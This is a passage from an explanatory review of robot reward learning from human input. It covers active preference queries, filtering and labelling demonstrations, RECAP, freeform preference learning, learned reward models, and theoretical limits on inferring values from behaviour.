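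Suppose β is 1 and the robot gives even odds to "the laptop matters" and "only speed matters", so H(w) is 1 bit. If it offers the near and wide routes, someone who cares about the laptop picks the wide one 88% of the time, and someone who cares only about speed picks it 12%. The expected gain is 0.47 bits. Offering the middle and wide routes has an expected gain of only 0.16 bits, because the two kinds of people would answer more similarly.

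If the robot offers two trajectories that differ only in the tilt of the cup, the information gain is zero. The robot may have no idea which one the person will pick, but both reward functions make the same prediction, so the robot can't use the answer to tell the functions apart. A robot that chooses questions by information gain therefore avoids those that are merely hard to answer and favours those that separate the remaining possibilities.

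The calculation uses the robot's current beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the true weight on the laptop is 0.5, but erratic demonstrations have left the robot with a belief that is a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true weight is five standard deviations from the centre, so the robot considers it about 270,000 times less probable than 0. If the weight were 0, a person comparing two trajectories that differ only in their distance to the laptop would be equally likely to choose either, so one answer can at most double the odds of the true weight against 0. The person would have to give at least 19 answers before the robot considered the true weight as probable as 0. The robot may not ask about the laptop, because it is already confident that the laptop doesn't matter.

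### Correcting the beliefs before asking

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, deal with this by editing the robot's beliefs before it asks anything. They summarise what it learned from the demonstrations as a bell curve over all the weights and divide the features into three groups:

- For features that the demonstrations showed well, the robot keeps its estimate and its confidence.
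- For neglected features, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally likely, within an overall limit on the length of the weight vector.
- For irrelevant features, it centres its belief on zero, because any other weight probably reflects a coincidence, such as an apple that happened to lie near several of the paths.

Most of the remaining uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so a robot that chooses questions by information gain will ask about them without further instructions. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on when comparing the two trajectories. If it does, it sets β to zero for the other features when it interprets the answer.

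Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying coffee past a laptop and another carrying a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. After five questions, their method earned 13.0% more reward on average than standard active learning, which started from the uncorrected beliefs. After ten questions, it earned 11.3% more. The largest difference was 30.8%, after four questions in one of the 20 settings. A version that corrected only the irrelevant features did better than the standard method but worse than the full correction, so much of the gain came from discarding misleading conclusions about neglected features. When the diagnosis is wrong, though, the robot discards something it had learned correctly and has to ask about it again.

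In simulation, telling people what to focus on helped for the first few questions when they had neglected one feature, but then the reward began to fall. The robot could learn from the answers that the laptop mattered, but not how to weigh it against keeping the cup upright. The limit on the length of the weight vector made this worse. If the limit is 1 and the laptop's weight grows to 0.8, the weight for keeping the cup upright can't exceed 0.6, even if it was 0.9 before and nobody has said that it matters less. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot becomes surer about the neglected features, but haven't tested when or how quickly to do it.

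Twelve people then answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks in four conditions, with and without the corrected beliefs and with and without an explanation. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward:

| Change | F(1, 11) | p | Effect size (partial η², from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected beliefs | 126.68 | < 0.001 | 0.920 |
| Explanation | 71.92 | < 0.001 | 0.867 |
| Extra benefit of combining them | 15.33 | 0.002 | 0.582 |

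Each change helped by about the same amount on its own. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose easier to understand (p = 0.026), and reduced the workload from about 25 to 17 points out of 100. Participants still didn't rank the conditions with explanations significantly higher, and some disliked having to concentrate on a single feature. One was unsure how much to prioritize that feature over everything else, information the simulated robots also failed to get.

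These effects are much clearer than those in the study of ASQ, but the conditions were more favourable. The robot was told exactly which features were well shown, neglected or irrelevant. The initial demonstrations were the same for every participant and came from a simulated person who ignored one feature completely. Real demonstrators are likely to neglect features only partly, and a robot would have to infer from the variances which features they neglected.

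Merker and colleagues also compared the workload with that of the people in the earlier study who had given demonstrations after an explanation. Comparisons were far less physically demanding than demonstrations, at 3.8 points against 31.7 (p = 0.002). Overall workload did not differ significantly (17.4 against 24.2), and the two groups were different people.

In trials with a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen, when the initial demonstrations neglected the distance to a cat, the robot using the standard method still carried the knife too close to it after ten questions. The robot with corrected beliefs kept clear. A feature can also be on the list and still measure the wrong thing. In the same trials, the robot computed its distance to the stove from the centre of the cooktop, so it could pass close to the stove's edge and still get a good score.

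### What people usually care about

FLEX, ASQ and the follow-up to ASQ all use a language model to guess what a typical person would want. ASQ and its follow-up use the guess to decide which features are irrelevant, and FLEX uses it to decide how broadly a remark applies. The guess saves people a lot of effort. Without it, a robot that sees the distance to a fork vary between demonstrations would have to ask whether the fork matters.

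A language model's common sense works less well for unusual preferences. In the coffee experiments, a wooden bowl on the table was one of the objects that didn't matter. Suppose, though, that the bowl belonged to the owner's grandmother and coffee would stain it. Merker and colleagues prompt the language model to judge whether "a typical human would consider" a feature necessary, and to answer no if it is unclear whether the feature would make a difference. ASQ then drops the feature entirely, so the robot will never ask about the bowl, however carefully the owner steers around it. FLEX can add the bowl if the owner mentions it, but the FLEX paper acknowledges that the language model's common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences.

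The follow-up is less absolute. It asks the language model ten times about each feature and treats the feature as irrelevant if most of the answers say it is. The more answers agree, the more strongly the robot believes that the feature's weight is zero, so enough comparisons could in principle overturn that belief. But even if four of the ten answers say that the bowl matters, the belief is still 60% as strong as it would be if all ten agreed that it doesn't. The ten answers also come from the same model, so they show how consistent the model is, not how many people would agree with it. And once the robot tells the owner to focus on the laptop, it assumes that the bowl had no influence on their answer, so the answer can't correct a mistaken belief that the bowl is irrelevant.

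The demonstrations may contain the evidence that the language model lacks. If the bowl is in a different place each time but the cup is always 40 centimetres from it, the owner is probably keeping that distance on purpose. ASQ misses this because it drops the bowl before computing any variances. Keeping every feature until the variances are computed would make the calculation larger, since four features have 16 possible sets of neglected features and eight have 256. But the robot could at least check each feature's variance before dropping it, and keep any feature that the person seems to be controlling.

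When a feature varies widely across demonstrations, they can't show whether the person was distracted or didn't care about it, and the language model can only predict what most people would say. Merker and colleagues suggest a future version should name the feature and ask whether it matters before requesting any demonstrations. An owner who plans to throw the laptop away could then say no.

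## Using human input to train large robot models, and checking the rewards they learn

In most of the studies so far, a dozen or so people each gave a robot a few demonstrations or answers. Large robot models learn from far more input, mostly from people who will never meet the robot's owner. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model that the company Physical Intelligence trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and kinds of robot. A model like this has no list of features and weights, so an owner can't look up the weight for laptops and change it.

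### Imitating the operators

Most of these demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot's arms by remote control while the robot records its camera images and the operator's commands. The model learns to predict the commands. Training looks for the policy π that maximises the average of

log π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ | oₜ, c)

where oₜ is what the robot's cameras and joint sensors register at time t, c is the written instruction, and aₜ to aₜ₊ₕ are the operator's next few commands.

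The formula treats whatever operators usually do in a situation as what the robot should do, and has no term for what they wanted. In the maximum-entropy example, seven of ten demonstrations took the wide route past the laptop and one took the near route. A robot that infers a reward from them always takes the wide route. A policy that imitates them perfectly takes the wide route 70% of the time and the near route 10% of the time. Imitation can't turn one slip into a firm false belief, as a high β can, but it reproduces slips about as often as people make them.

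Policies that predict a single average movement do worse. If half the operators pass the laptop on the left and half on the right, the average route goes over the keyboard. Current models avoid this with flow matching, which turns random numbers into a plausible sequence of commands in several small steps. The robot passes on the left or right depending on the random numbers.

Remote control adds its own errors. *RDGen* (2026) lists jitter, delays, hesitation and corrective movements. Skill with one robot also doesn't fully carry over to another. In *π0.7*, a paper on a later Physical Intelligence model, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) asked ten of the company's most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice, to fold shirts with a pair of industrial arms. The operators had never done this task with these arms, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time. π0.7, which had no training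 data of laundry being folded with these arms, succeeded 80% of the time.

### Sorting good demonstrations from bad ones

The traditional remedy is to filter the data. *CogACT2* (2026) describes a pipeline that corrects camera names and invalid instructions, detects corrupted images, and cuts out redundant or irregular movement, leaving about 9,800 hours of demonstrations in 2.5 million episodes. This filtering keeps the policy from learning unnecessary movements, but it could also remove deliberate ones, because an operator who slows down beside a laptop to be careful looks much like one who is hesitating.

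Ai and colleagues keep the poor demonstrations and label each one with its duration, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any segments in which the robot makes a mistake. People assign the scores and mark the mistakes. During training, the researchers include these labels in the model's instruction but leave some out at random so that the model can also work without them. When the robot is working, the instruction always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a duration shorter than that of 85% of the recorded episodes.

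Suppose that 20 of 100 demonstrations carry the coffee over the laptop. Annotators give 40 demonstrations a score of 5, and only two of those 40 go over the laptop. A policy trained to imitate all 100 goes over the laptop 20% of the time. Training on only the 40 lowers this to 5%, but discards whatever the robot could have learned from the other 60 about handling cups. A policy trained on all 100 with their scores can also reach 5% when given a target score of 5, while still learning from those 60. Both methods help only if annotators mark demonstrations down for going over the laptop, rather than checking only that the cup arrives upright.

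To test the labels, Ai and colleagues sorted their data on folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. They trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of it, once with labels and once without. Without labels, adding worse demonstrations could make the model worse. With labels, the model kept improving as the data grew, even though average quality fell. This is good evidence against throwing away the worse demonstrations, although it comes from a single laundry task.

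### Learning from the robot's own attempts

A policy that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations. Amin and colleagues therefore let the robot practise, using a method they call RECAP:

1. The robot attempts the task. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network, the value function V, learns to predict how the rest of an attempt will go. Every step costs 1 point and a failure costs a large penalty, so for successful attempts V is minus the number of steps still to go.
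3. For each action, the method computes the advantage, which is the reward over the next N steps, plus V after those steps, minus V before them.
4. It labels the action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "negative" otherwise. Actions from expert corrections are always "positive".
5. The policy trains on all the data with these labels. Afterwards, the robot's instruction asks for "positive" actions.

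Suppose V predicts 100 more steps. Ten steps later it predicts 80, so the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, and the robot is ahead of schedule. If the robot instead fumbles the cup during those ten steps and V then predicts 150, the advantage is −60.

When making espresso and folding varied laundry, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour after training with RECAP as after learning from demonstrations alone, and it failed about half as often. For folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised successes per hour by 50% without expert corrections. Amin and colleagues also tried weighting, a common alternative in which actions with a low advantage count for little in training. With the same data, the robot then had a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly.

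The reward here consists of success and speed, which is a problem for the coffee task. Suppose that from the point where the paths divide, the straight path over the laptop takes 80 steps and the detour takes 110. If half the attempts use each path and people label both as successes, V predicts 95 more steps at that point. The straight path then has an advantage of 15 and the detour −15, so with a threshold of zero, the robot learns to carry coffee over the laptop.

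People can prevent this by labelling such attempts as failures. In one experiment, a T-shirt counted as folded only if its collar was centred and facing up, which the robot had often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time, without corrections or new demonstrations. The robot learned what people wanted from their definition of success, so someone had to decide in advance that the collar mattered.

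Amin and colleagues write that the rule that corrections are always "positive" is reasonable "if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions". They also acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, keeps the rule. If someone corrects the robot by moving the cup away from the laptop but over a phone, both methods train the robot to do the same.

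### Comparing trajectories on one quality at a time

Comparing two robot attempts can show which was better even when both succeeded, unlike labeling each a success or failure. But an overall judgment doesn't show the reasons for it. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead ask people to watch videos of two trajectories and say which robot did better on each of several axes, such as speed, smoothness or care. People can name the axes themselves.

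Suppose a robot can carry coffee quickly over a laptop or slowly around it, and annotators split evenly on which trajectory is better overall. Under the usual comparison formula, an even split fits best when the two rewards are equal, so the robot learns the same thing as it would from two identical trajectories. If people judge speed and care separately, they can all agree that the first trajectory was faster and the second more careful.

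The reward model r(τ | l) therefore takes the name of an axis, l, as an input. For a pair of trajectories judged on K axes, its training loss is

−Σ log σ((2yₖ − 1) × [r(τ₁ | lₖ) − r(τ₂ | lₖ)])

where the sum runs over the K axes and yₖ is 1 if the person preferred τ₁ on axis k and 0 if they preferred τ₂. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the comparison formula with β set to 1, for two rewards that differ by x. Suppose the model scores the fast trajectory 0.5 higher on care and the annotator disagrees. The loss for that answer is −log σ(−0.5), or 0.97. If the annotator had agreed, it would have been 0.47. Because the reward model starts from a network that already handles language, it can treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same axis.

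The policy then learns to imitate every trajectory in the data, with that trajectory's scores written into the instruction as standard deviations from the average, for example "speed: 1.2, smooth: −0.8". To get good behaviour, the user asks for high scores.

Torne and colleagues tested the method, FPL, on a real robot arm with 20 trials per task. Filtered imitation copied the original demonstrations and the robot's successful attempts. The version with overall preferences used about as many judgments as FPL, except for the shorts, where matching that number would have cost too much.

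| Task | Filtered imitation | Overall preferences | FPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Put toast on a plate | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 34% | 75% |

FPL's average is 38 percentage points above the next best method, but the cube task exaggerates the gap, which is 33 points without it. In that task, the correct bowl changes from trial to trial, and FPL is the only method in the table whose scores let the user specify a bowl. FPL's result with toast is the most relevant to learning what people want, because only in that task, out of the four, did annotators choose their own axes. They used 41 different labels, including some about hygiene. When giving an overall preference, they had to decide whether it was worse to drop the toast or to touch it with the gripper.

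In a simulated task with two objects, FPL succeeded 84% of the time and a policy trained on overall preferences 79%, a difference within the margin of error. Advantage conditioning, the approach behind RECAP, succeeded only 17% of the time because the data contained few complete successes. Separate axes had a clearer benefit in another simulation. The demonstrations showed a nut being placed on the left peg either quickly or slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. FPL learned to place the nut on the right peg quickly, taking about a third less time than a policy trained on overall preferences.

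With FPL, though, nobody specifies how much speed the robot should give up for more care, as weights would. Torne and colleagues list choosing the target scores as an open problem. If someone asks for top scores on two axes that conflict, the comparisons don't determine what the robot should do. The method also discards answers that two trajectories are equal on an axis, although these are evidence that the difference is small. An annotator who doesn't notice the laptop also won't name it as an axis.

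### Checking a learned reward against people

FPL needs new comparisons for every task, whereas an embodied reward model is meant to work for any task. It takes a video of a robot and a written task description, and scores each moment of the video. Developers use these scores to train policies, choose between possible actions, and evaluate robots without human judges, so errors in the scores can affect all three.

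*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three such models with human judgments from RoboArena. In RoboArena, people at several sites give robots tasks, watch different policies attempt them, and score each attempt from 0 to 100. ReWiND learned from successful demonstrations and artificially altered copies of them. Dopamine is a vision-language model (one that takes in images and text) further trained to estimate progress. GVL prompts a general model, here GPT-5 from August 2025, to estimate progress without extra training.

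For each attempt, the researchers added up the model's scores over the whole video. They then took all pairs of attempts at the same task that had received different human scores, and calculated

accuracy = pairs that the model and the person put in the same order / all such pairs

Suppose a person gives three coffee deliveries 90, 60 and 20 points, and the model's totals are 7, 5 and 6. The model ranks two of the three pairs in the same order as the person, so its accuracy is 0.67. Random guessing would average 0.5.

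The three models' accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.77 for picking up and placing objects, in the low or middle 0.6s for turning objects and pouring, and between 0.52 and 0.62, close to guessing, for using tools. Some of the decline may come from the human scores, since two people might often disagree about which attempt at wiping a whiteboard was better, and no model can agree with both.

The models also give high scores to failures. In one video, a robot was supposed to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave it high scores. In another, a robot spilled nuts beside a plate while the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports a cruder mistake by four other models. A robot that was supposed to put an onion in a pot left it on the table and put an egg on the pot instead. The models scored this 4 or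 5 out of 5, when the right score was 1.

This happens partly because of how developers create the training scores. In a successful demonstration with T frames, ReWiND's target for frame t is t/T, so the score should rise steadily from 0 to 1. If every real video in the training data ends in success, a model can do well by recognising how far along the task is. A cup above the keyboard is halfway to its destination, so it gets a score of about 0.5.

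The accuracy measure can't detect this kind of over-rewarding by itself, because adding the same bonus to every attempt doesn't change their ranking. Tian and colleagues describe the over-rewarding as systematic, but their main results support this only with a few individual videos. The numbers in those results show errors in ranking.

Over-rewarding can still harm training in practice. *RoboReward* (2026) presents two reward models and a test set with human-verified labels. The larger model was the most accurate of 22 tested, and the general-purpose models had large gaps in accuracy that varied between robots and scenes. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used the smaller RoboReward model to train a real robot. The model often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The robot's success rate rose from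 20% to 55% with this model, and to 85% with Robometer, their own reward model.

### Do reward models need more failures?

Tian and colleagues argue that reward models are too optimistic because they have seen too little bad behaviour. Robot failures are expensive and sometimes dangerous to produce, and researchers who want robots to imitate experts usually delete them. To test whether failures would help, they gave GVL three kinds of examples before asking it to score new attempts:

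- Written descriptions of common failures made little or no difference.
- Adding videos of the failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects, but not on the harder ones.
- Adding a score for every moment of the failed attempt raised accuracy by about 10% on pouring and using tools.

GVL, rather than people, produced the moment-by-moment scores. It scored each pair of attempts ten times, and the researchers kept a set of scores that put the two attempts in the same order as the human evaluator had. On the hard tasks, then, the model needed both examples of bad behaviour and information about how bad a person had found it. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the experiment doesn't show that a large collection of failures would help with new tasks.

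Liang and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they trained Robometer both with and without failures. They measured how well each version ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Training | τ, new real scenes | τ, new simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in successful attempts | 0.31 | 0.63 |
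| The same, plus comparisons without real failures | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| The same, plus comparisons with failures | 0.64 | 0.92 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.54 means 77%. Failures helped in both settings, but in the real scenes, more of the improvement came from comparisons that needed no failures. The researchers made these comparisons by playing part of a successful video backwards or pairing a video with the instruction for a different task. Tian and colleagues are right that such tricks can't imitate every real failure, but they seem worth trying before collecting real failures.

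Real failures are most useful as training data when a model must detect small errors. A gripper that is one millimetre off, for example, can look almost right and still miss. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pick which of two images shows more progress. On eight simulated kitchen tasks, Gemini 3 without extra training was right 54.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained only on successes reached 88.6%, and one trained on both successes and failures reached 93.6%. On pairs that compare a success with a failure, which matter most here, training only on successes cut accuracy by 26%. Using the model trained on both to choose between a robot's possible actions raised the success rate on real tasks by an average of 11%.

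Those failures came from the policy that the model later judged, and they started from the same positions as the successes. Sudhakar and colleagues stress that each policy fails in its own ways, which somewhat weakens the case for a large shared collection of failures. However, their model also worked on tasks it hadn't trained on. A team with its own robot may learn more from keeping that robot's failures than from downloading someone else's.

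Tian and colleagues answer several objections to collecting failures. One is that reward models lack touch and sound, but people judged the same attempts without feeling the forces involved. Another is that a reward model could estimate its own uncertainty instead, but a model trained only on successes has no data on how often it would approve of a failure. Engineers could also write rules that a computer can check, such as a minimum distance between cup and laptop. Such rules work well when someone has thought of them, and Tian and colleagues expect them to complement learned rewards.

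There is a strong case for keeping data from the failures that robots already produce, because doing so takes little effort and the measured benefit is consistent. Deliberately producing dangerous behaviour is harder to justify, and Tian and colleagues mostly don't ask for it. Their results suggest spending part of the effort on human judgments of the failures, since the videos alone didn't help with the hardest tasks.

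### What remains of the human model

The comparison formula has survived better than the other explicit models of people in earlier sections. FPL uses it with β fixed at 1 for every annotator and every axis, so an annotator who answers at random counts as much as a careful one. Liang and colleagues also train Robometer on comparisons, but without this formula. Their network takes both videos together as input and directly predicts which is better, instead of calculating the probability from the difference between two rewards. The training program, rather than a person, labels these comparisons by ranking a success above a failure.

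Quality scores have partly replaced β. Both determine how much the robot relies on a demonstration, but β measures how closely a person follows their own wants, while a quality score measures how closely a demonstration matches what an annotator thinks is good. RECAP uses what an expert did during a takeover, but infers nothing from when the expert chose to step in or when they left the robot alone, though both could be informative. It uses the value function to evaluate the stretches without intervention.

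Methods for training large robot models on human input have mostly dropped the choice set and the models of false beliefs, limited attention and short planning. If most operators misjudge depth on their screens and hold the cup too high, the policy will hold it too high as well. These methods also don't keep a posterior over what people want, so they can't calculate which question would be most informative. People have to notice what is missing and say so.

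A person can still correct such a robot in words, but the robot may learn nothing from it. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, leave the policy unchanged and turn a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a brief adjustment of its commands. This can fix a movement that is too short or too weak, which was the problem in under a quarter of the instructions on which two large models failed. It can't help a robot that has picked the wrong object or lost track of the plan. After the researchers moved a real robot's base, one sentence per run raised its success at picking up and placing familiar objects from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30. A small vision-language model that watched simulated failures and wrote the corrections itself fixed none of them, apparently because it couldn't estimate how large the error was or when it happened.

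The robot replays the adjustment exactly, without estimating why the person asked for it. In a simulated task of putting a mug into a microwave, Kwon and colleagues applied one correction to all 50 attempts. With the correction, five of the nine failed attempts succeeded, but eight of the 41 successful ones failed.

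## How far behaviour can reveal what a person values

A detour around a laptop depends on what the person wanted and on how they turned that into movement, and a robot sees neither. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call whatever turns a reward function into behaviour the "planner". A person's planner includes their skill, biases and confusions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a robot cannot work out both the planner and the reward function from behaviour alone.

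### Three explanations of one detour

When the laptop is in the middle of the table, the careful person from the first example takes the detour. At least three explanations fit:

| How the person chooses | What they want | Straight path | Detour | What a robot with that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest score | Little travel, no coffee above the laptop | −18 | −11 | Take the detour |
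| Picks the lowest score | Long trips, coffee above the laptop | 18 | 11 | Hold the cup over the keyboard for as long as it can |
| Follows a fixed routine and ignores the scores | Nothing | 0 | 0 | Anything at all |

The explanations also give the same path for every other table. Reversing the sign of every score reverses the ranking of paths, so someone who picks the lowest-ranked path under the reversed scores takes the path that ranks highest under the original ones. The routine can produce the same paths by including a rule for each layout.

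Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person who gets a point for doing whatever they do and who considers only the next action. A robot that adopted this reward would copy the person, including their mistakes. Any reward function can fit any behaviour if the planner, the process that turns rewards into actions, is strange enough.

The noisily rational model has the same problem. Its predictions depend only on the product of β and the weights, so a β of −1 with the sign of every weight flipped makes the same predictions as a β of 1 with the original weights. Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This assumption is very plausible, but it doesn't come from the data.

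Caution can't fully protect a robot that knows nothing about the planner. Suppose one path is worth 1 point and the other −1, and the robot can't tell which is which. If it commits to either path, it may score 2 points less than it would have on the other. If it tosses a coin, it scores 1 point less on average than the better path would give, and no other strategy has a smaller worst case. This average shortfall is called regret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that for every way the robot could behave, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

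### Why more data and simpler explanations don't help

Armstrong and Mindermann assume in their proof that the robot has complete data on what the person would do in every situation, which is more than any real robot will have. Another demonstration would therefore add nothing. Asking the person doesn't help either, because an answer is also behaviour. Someone who always picks the option they want least might also say the opposite of what they want.

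When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a person does is a million characters long. Any full explanation of the person has to reproduce the same behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. The explanation that the person wants nothing and just runs this program is only a few characters longer, so it is about as short as a full explanation can be.

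The explanation with the reversed scores is about as short, since it replaces "highest" with "lowest" in the planner and flips the signs in the reward function. A robot that prefers short explanations therefore has no good reason to choose between someone who wants to protect the laptop and someone who wants it soaked but always fails to make that happen.

This argument depends on the programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that, like ordinary programming languages, can express simple operations such as reversing a sign with little code.

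They also argue that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. An explanation of their choices would have to include the size of that effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim about length is a conjecture supported by examples. Even if it is wrong, the robot still has a problem, because the reversed explanation is as short as the true one.

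Other measures of simplicity don't solve the robot's problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and find that the absurd explanations still score well. Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This rules out the explanation that the person wants nothing, but not the reversed explanation, whose planner and reward function are each as complex as the original ones.

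### How people read one another

The robot needs a normative assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for an assumption about people's rewards or planners that no observation of behaviour could supply. They compare this with David Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

Methods for learning a person's biases also make such assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed either that the person plans almost perfectly or that the robot already knows the reward in some tasks. Inferring the reward from the instructions given to the person is useful only if the person is trying to follow them.

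One objection to the proof is that people routinely infer what others want from their behaviour. Someone who sees a colleague knock a cup onto a keyboard knows at once that it was an accident, and other witnesses agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the witnesses must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. This reply is sound as a defence of the proof. People also know from their own experience what it is like to want one thing and do another, and they reasonably assume that others are similar, but a robot can't make that assumption on the same grounds.

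However, agreement between people doesn't show that they are right, and people don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People's shared assumptions are probably enough to tell whether somebody wants coffee on their laptop, but they are less useful for judging whether Alice, who bought the doughnut on her way to the vegetarian café, would have been better off without it.

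Examining how a person reaches a decision might help show what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a different Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, because she likes him, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. The reward functions for these two motives are exact opposites in this hand, but both explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. To do the same with a human brain, the engineer would first need further assumptions about which signals represent the cards and which represent Bob.

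The objection therefore doesn't refute the proof, but it does show that reward inference can work in practice. Engineers have to build in some assumptions. A few, such as a positive β, are hard to doubt, and engineers can get others from language models, with the weaknesses already described. The important questions are then how much remains uncertain when the assumptions are right, and how much goes wrong when they are slightly off.

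### What stays ambiguous when the human model is right

Suppose the person really is noisily rational, the robot knows their β, and it has watched long enough to know how often they take each action in each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which reward functions still fit:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

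Here π(a | s) is how often the person takes action a in state s, γ is their discount factor, and v(s) is the soft value of state s, the total reward they expect from there onwards. The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Any choice of v gives a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly, so one number per state remains free. If a table has 100 positions with five moves at each, the reward function has 500 values. The person's behaviour provides only 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities at each position must add up to 1.

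A robot can't identify a person's exact reward function from behaviour because it can't separate immediate reward from later reward. Suppose the arm can carry a cup from a shelf straight to the table, or put it on a tray first. We can take any reward function, add 9 points for reaching the tray, and subtract 10 for moving from the tray to the table. With a discount of 0.9, the later loss of 10 counts as 9 at the moment of choosing, so the changes cancel and the person behaves exactly as before.

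Confusing these reward functions does no harm if the robot plans with the same discount in the same setting. But with a discount of 0.8, the loss counts as only 8, and the tray route gains a point the person never intended. The ambiguity can therefore do harm when the robot reuses the reward in a new situation.

It is also possible to remove it. Suppose a second person wants the same things but has a discount of 0.8. The robot can infer from each person's choices how much better they find the tray route than the direct one:

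- First person: reward for reaching the tray + 0.9 × reward for leaving it − reward for going direct
- Second person: reward for reaching the tray + 0.8 × reward for leaving it − reward for going direct

Subtracting one from the other gives a tenth of the reward for leaving the tray, so the robot can calculate that reward. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that the behaviour of two people with the same reward function identifies that function, up to a constant added everywhere, if their discounts or the effects of their actions differ sufficiently. The constant doesn't affect what either person does.

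The proof assumes exact knowledge of behaviour, and small errors can grow. In the tray example, the robot multiplies the difference between the two people by ten, so an error of 0.2 points in that difference becomes an error of 2 points in the reward. Finding two people with identical wants and known discounts is also difficult. Moving the laptop between demonstrations by the same person is much easier, but the new layout has to change what the person's actions lead to, so changing only the tablecloth would not help.

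A single environment can be enough if the reward depends only on where the cup is, not on how it moves. Two positions are linked if the person can choose between them from some third position. If the outcome of every action is certain and chains of these links connect all the positions, the person's choices again reveal the reward up to a constant.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls ambiguity "experimental" if observing the person in more environments can remove it, and "representational" if it is a harmless difference such as an added constant. A robot that can choose any environments needs few of them, because the number grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Going from 100 states to 10,000 at most roughly doubles it. However, no set of environments can distinguish a person who always picks the lowest score from a careful person with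 the opposite scores, since the two behave the same way in all of them.

### How far a small error can spread

No model of a person will be exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. They measure the model's error by its divergence from the person, which is the average of log(true probability / assumed probability) over the person's actions. This divergence is zero if the model is perfect. They measure the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred reward weights and the true ones.

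Their discouraging first theorem shows that a robot can have an almost perfect model of how a person behaves and still infer the wrong values. Suppose a person doesn't care about the laptop but is strongly drawn to passing it at a distance of 40 centimetres, within a band thinner than a hair. Because the band is so thin, they land in it only once in a million trips, so a model that leaves out this habit is almost perfect. But if the robot's only demonstration falls inside the band, the robot sees the person keeping well away from the laptop and concludes that they care about it.

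Hong and colleagues prove that when actions vary continuously, for any set of demonstrations there is a possible person who is as close as you like to the assumed model in every state and under every reward function, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The error is more than half of the largest possible, even though the demonstrated actions are the ones this person is most inclined to take. Constructing such a person requires looking at the demonstrations first and then placing the person's departures from the model at exactly the demonstrated actions. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen by accident, which seems right.

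Their second theorem rules out such people with a condition called strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward weight. The curve has to bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c, so it can have only one peak. If raising the penalty on the laptop has begun to make a path less likely, raising it further can't make that path popular again. Under this condition,

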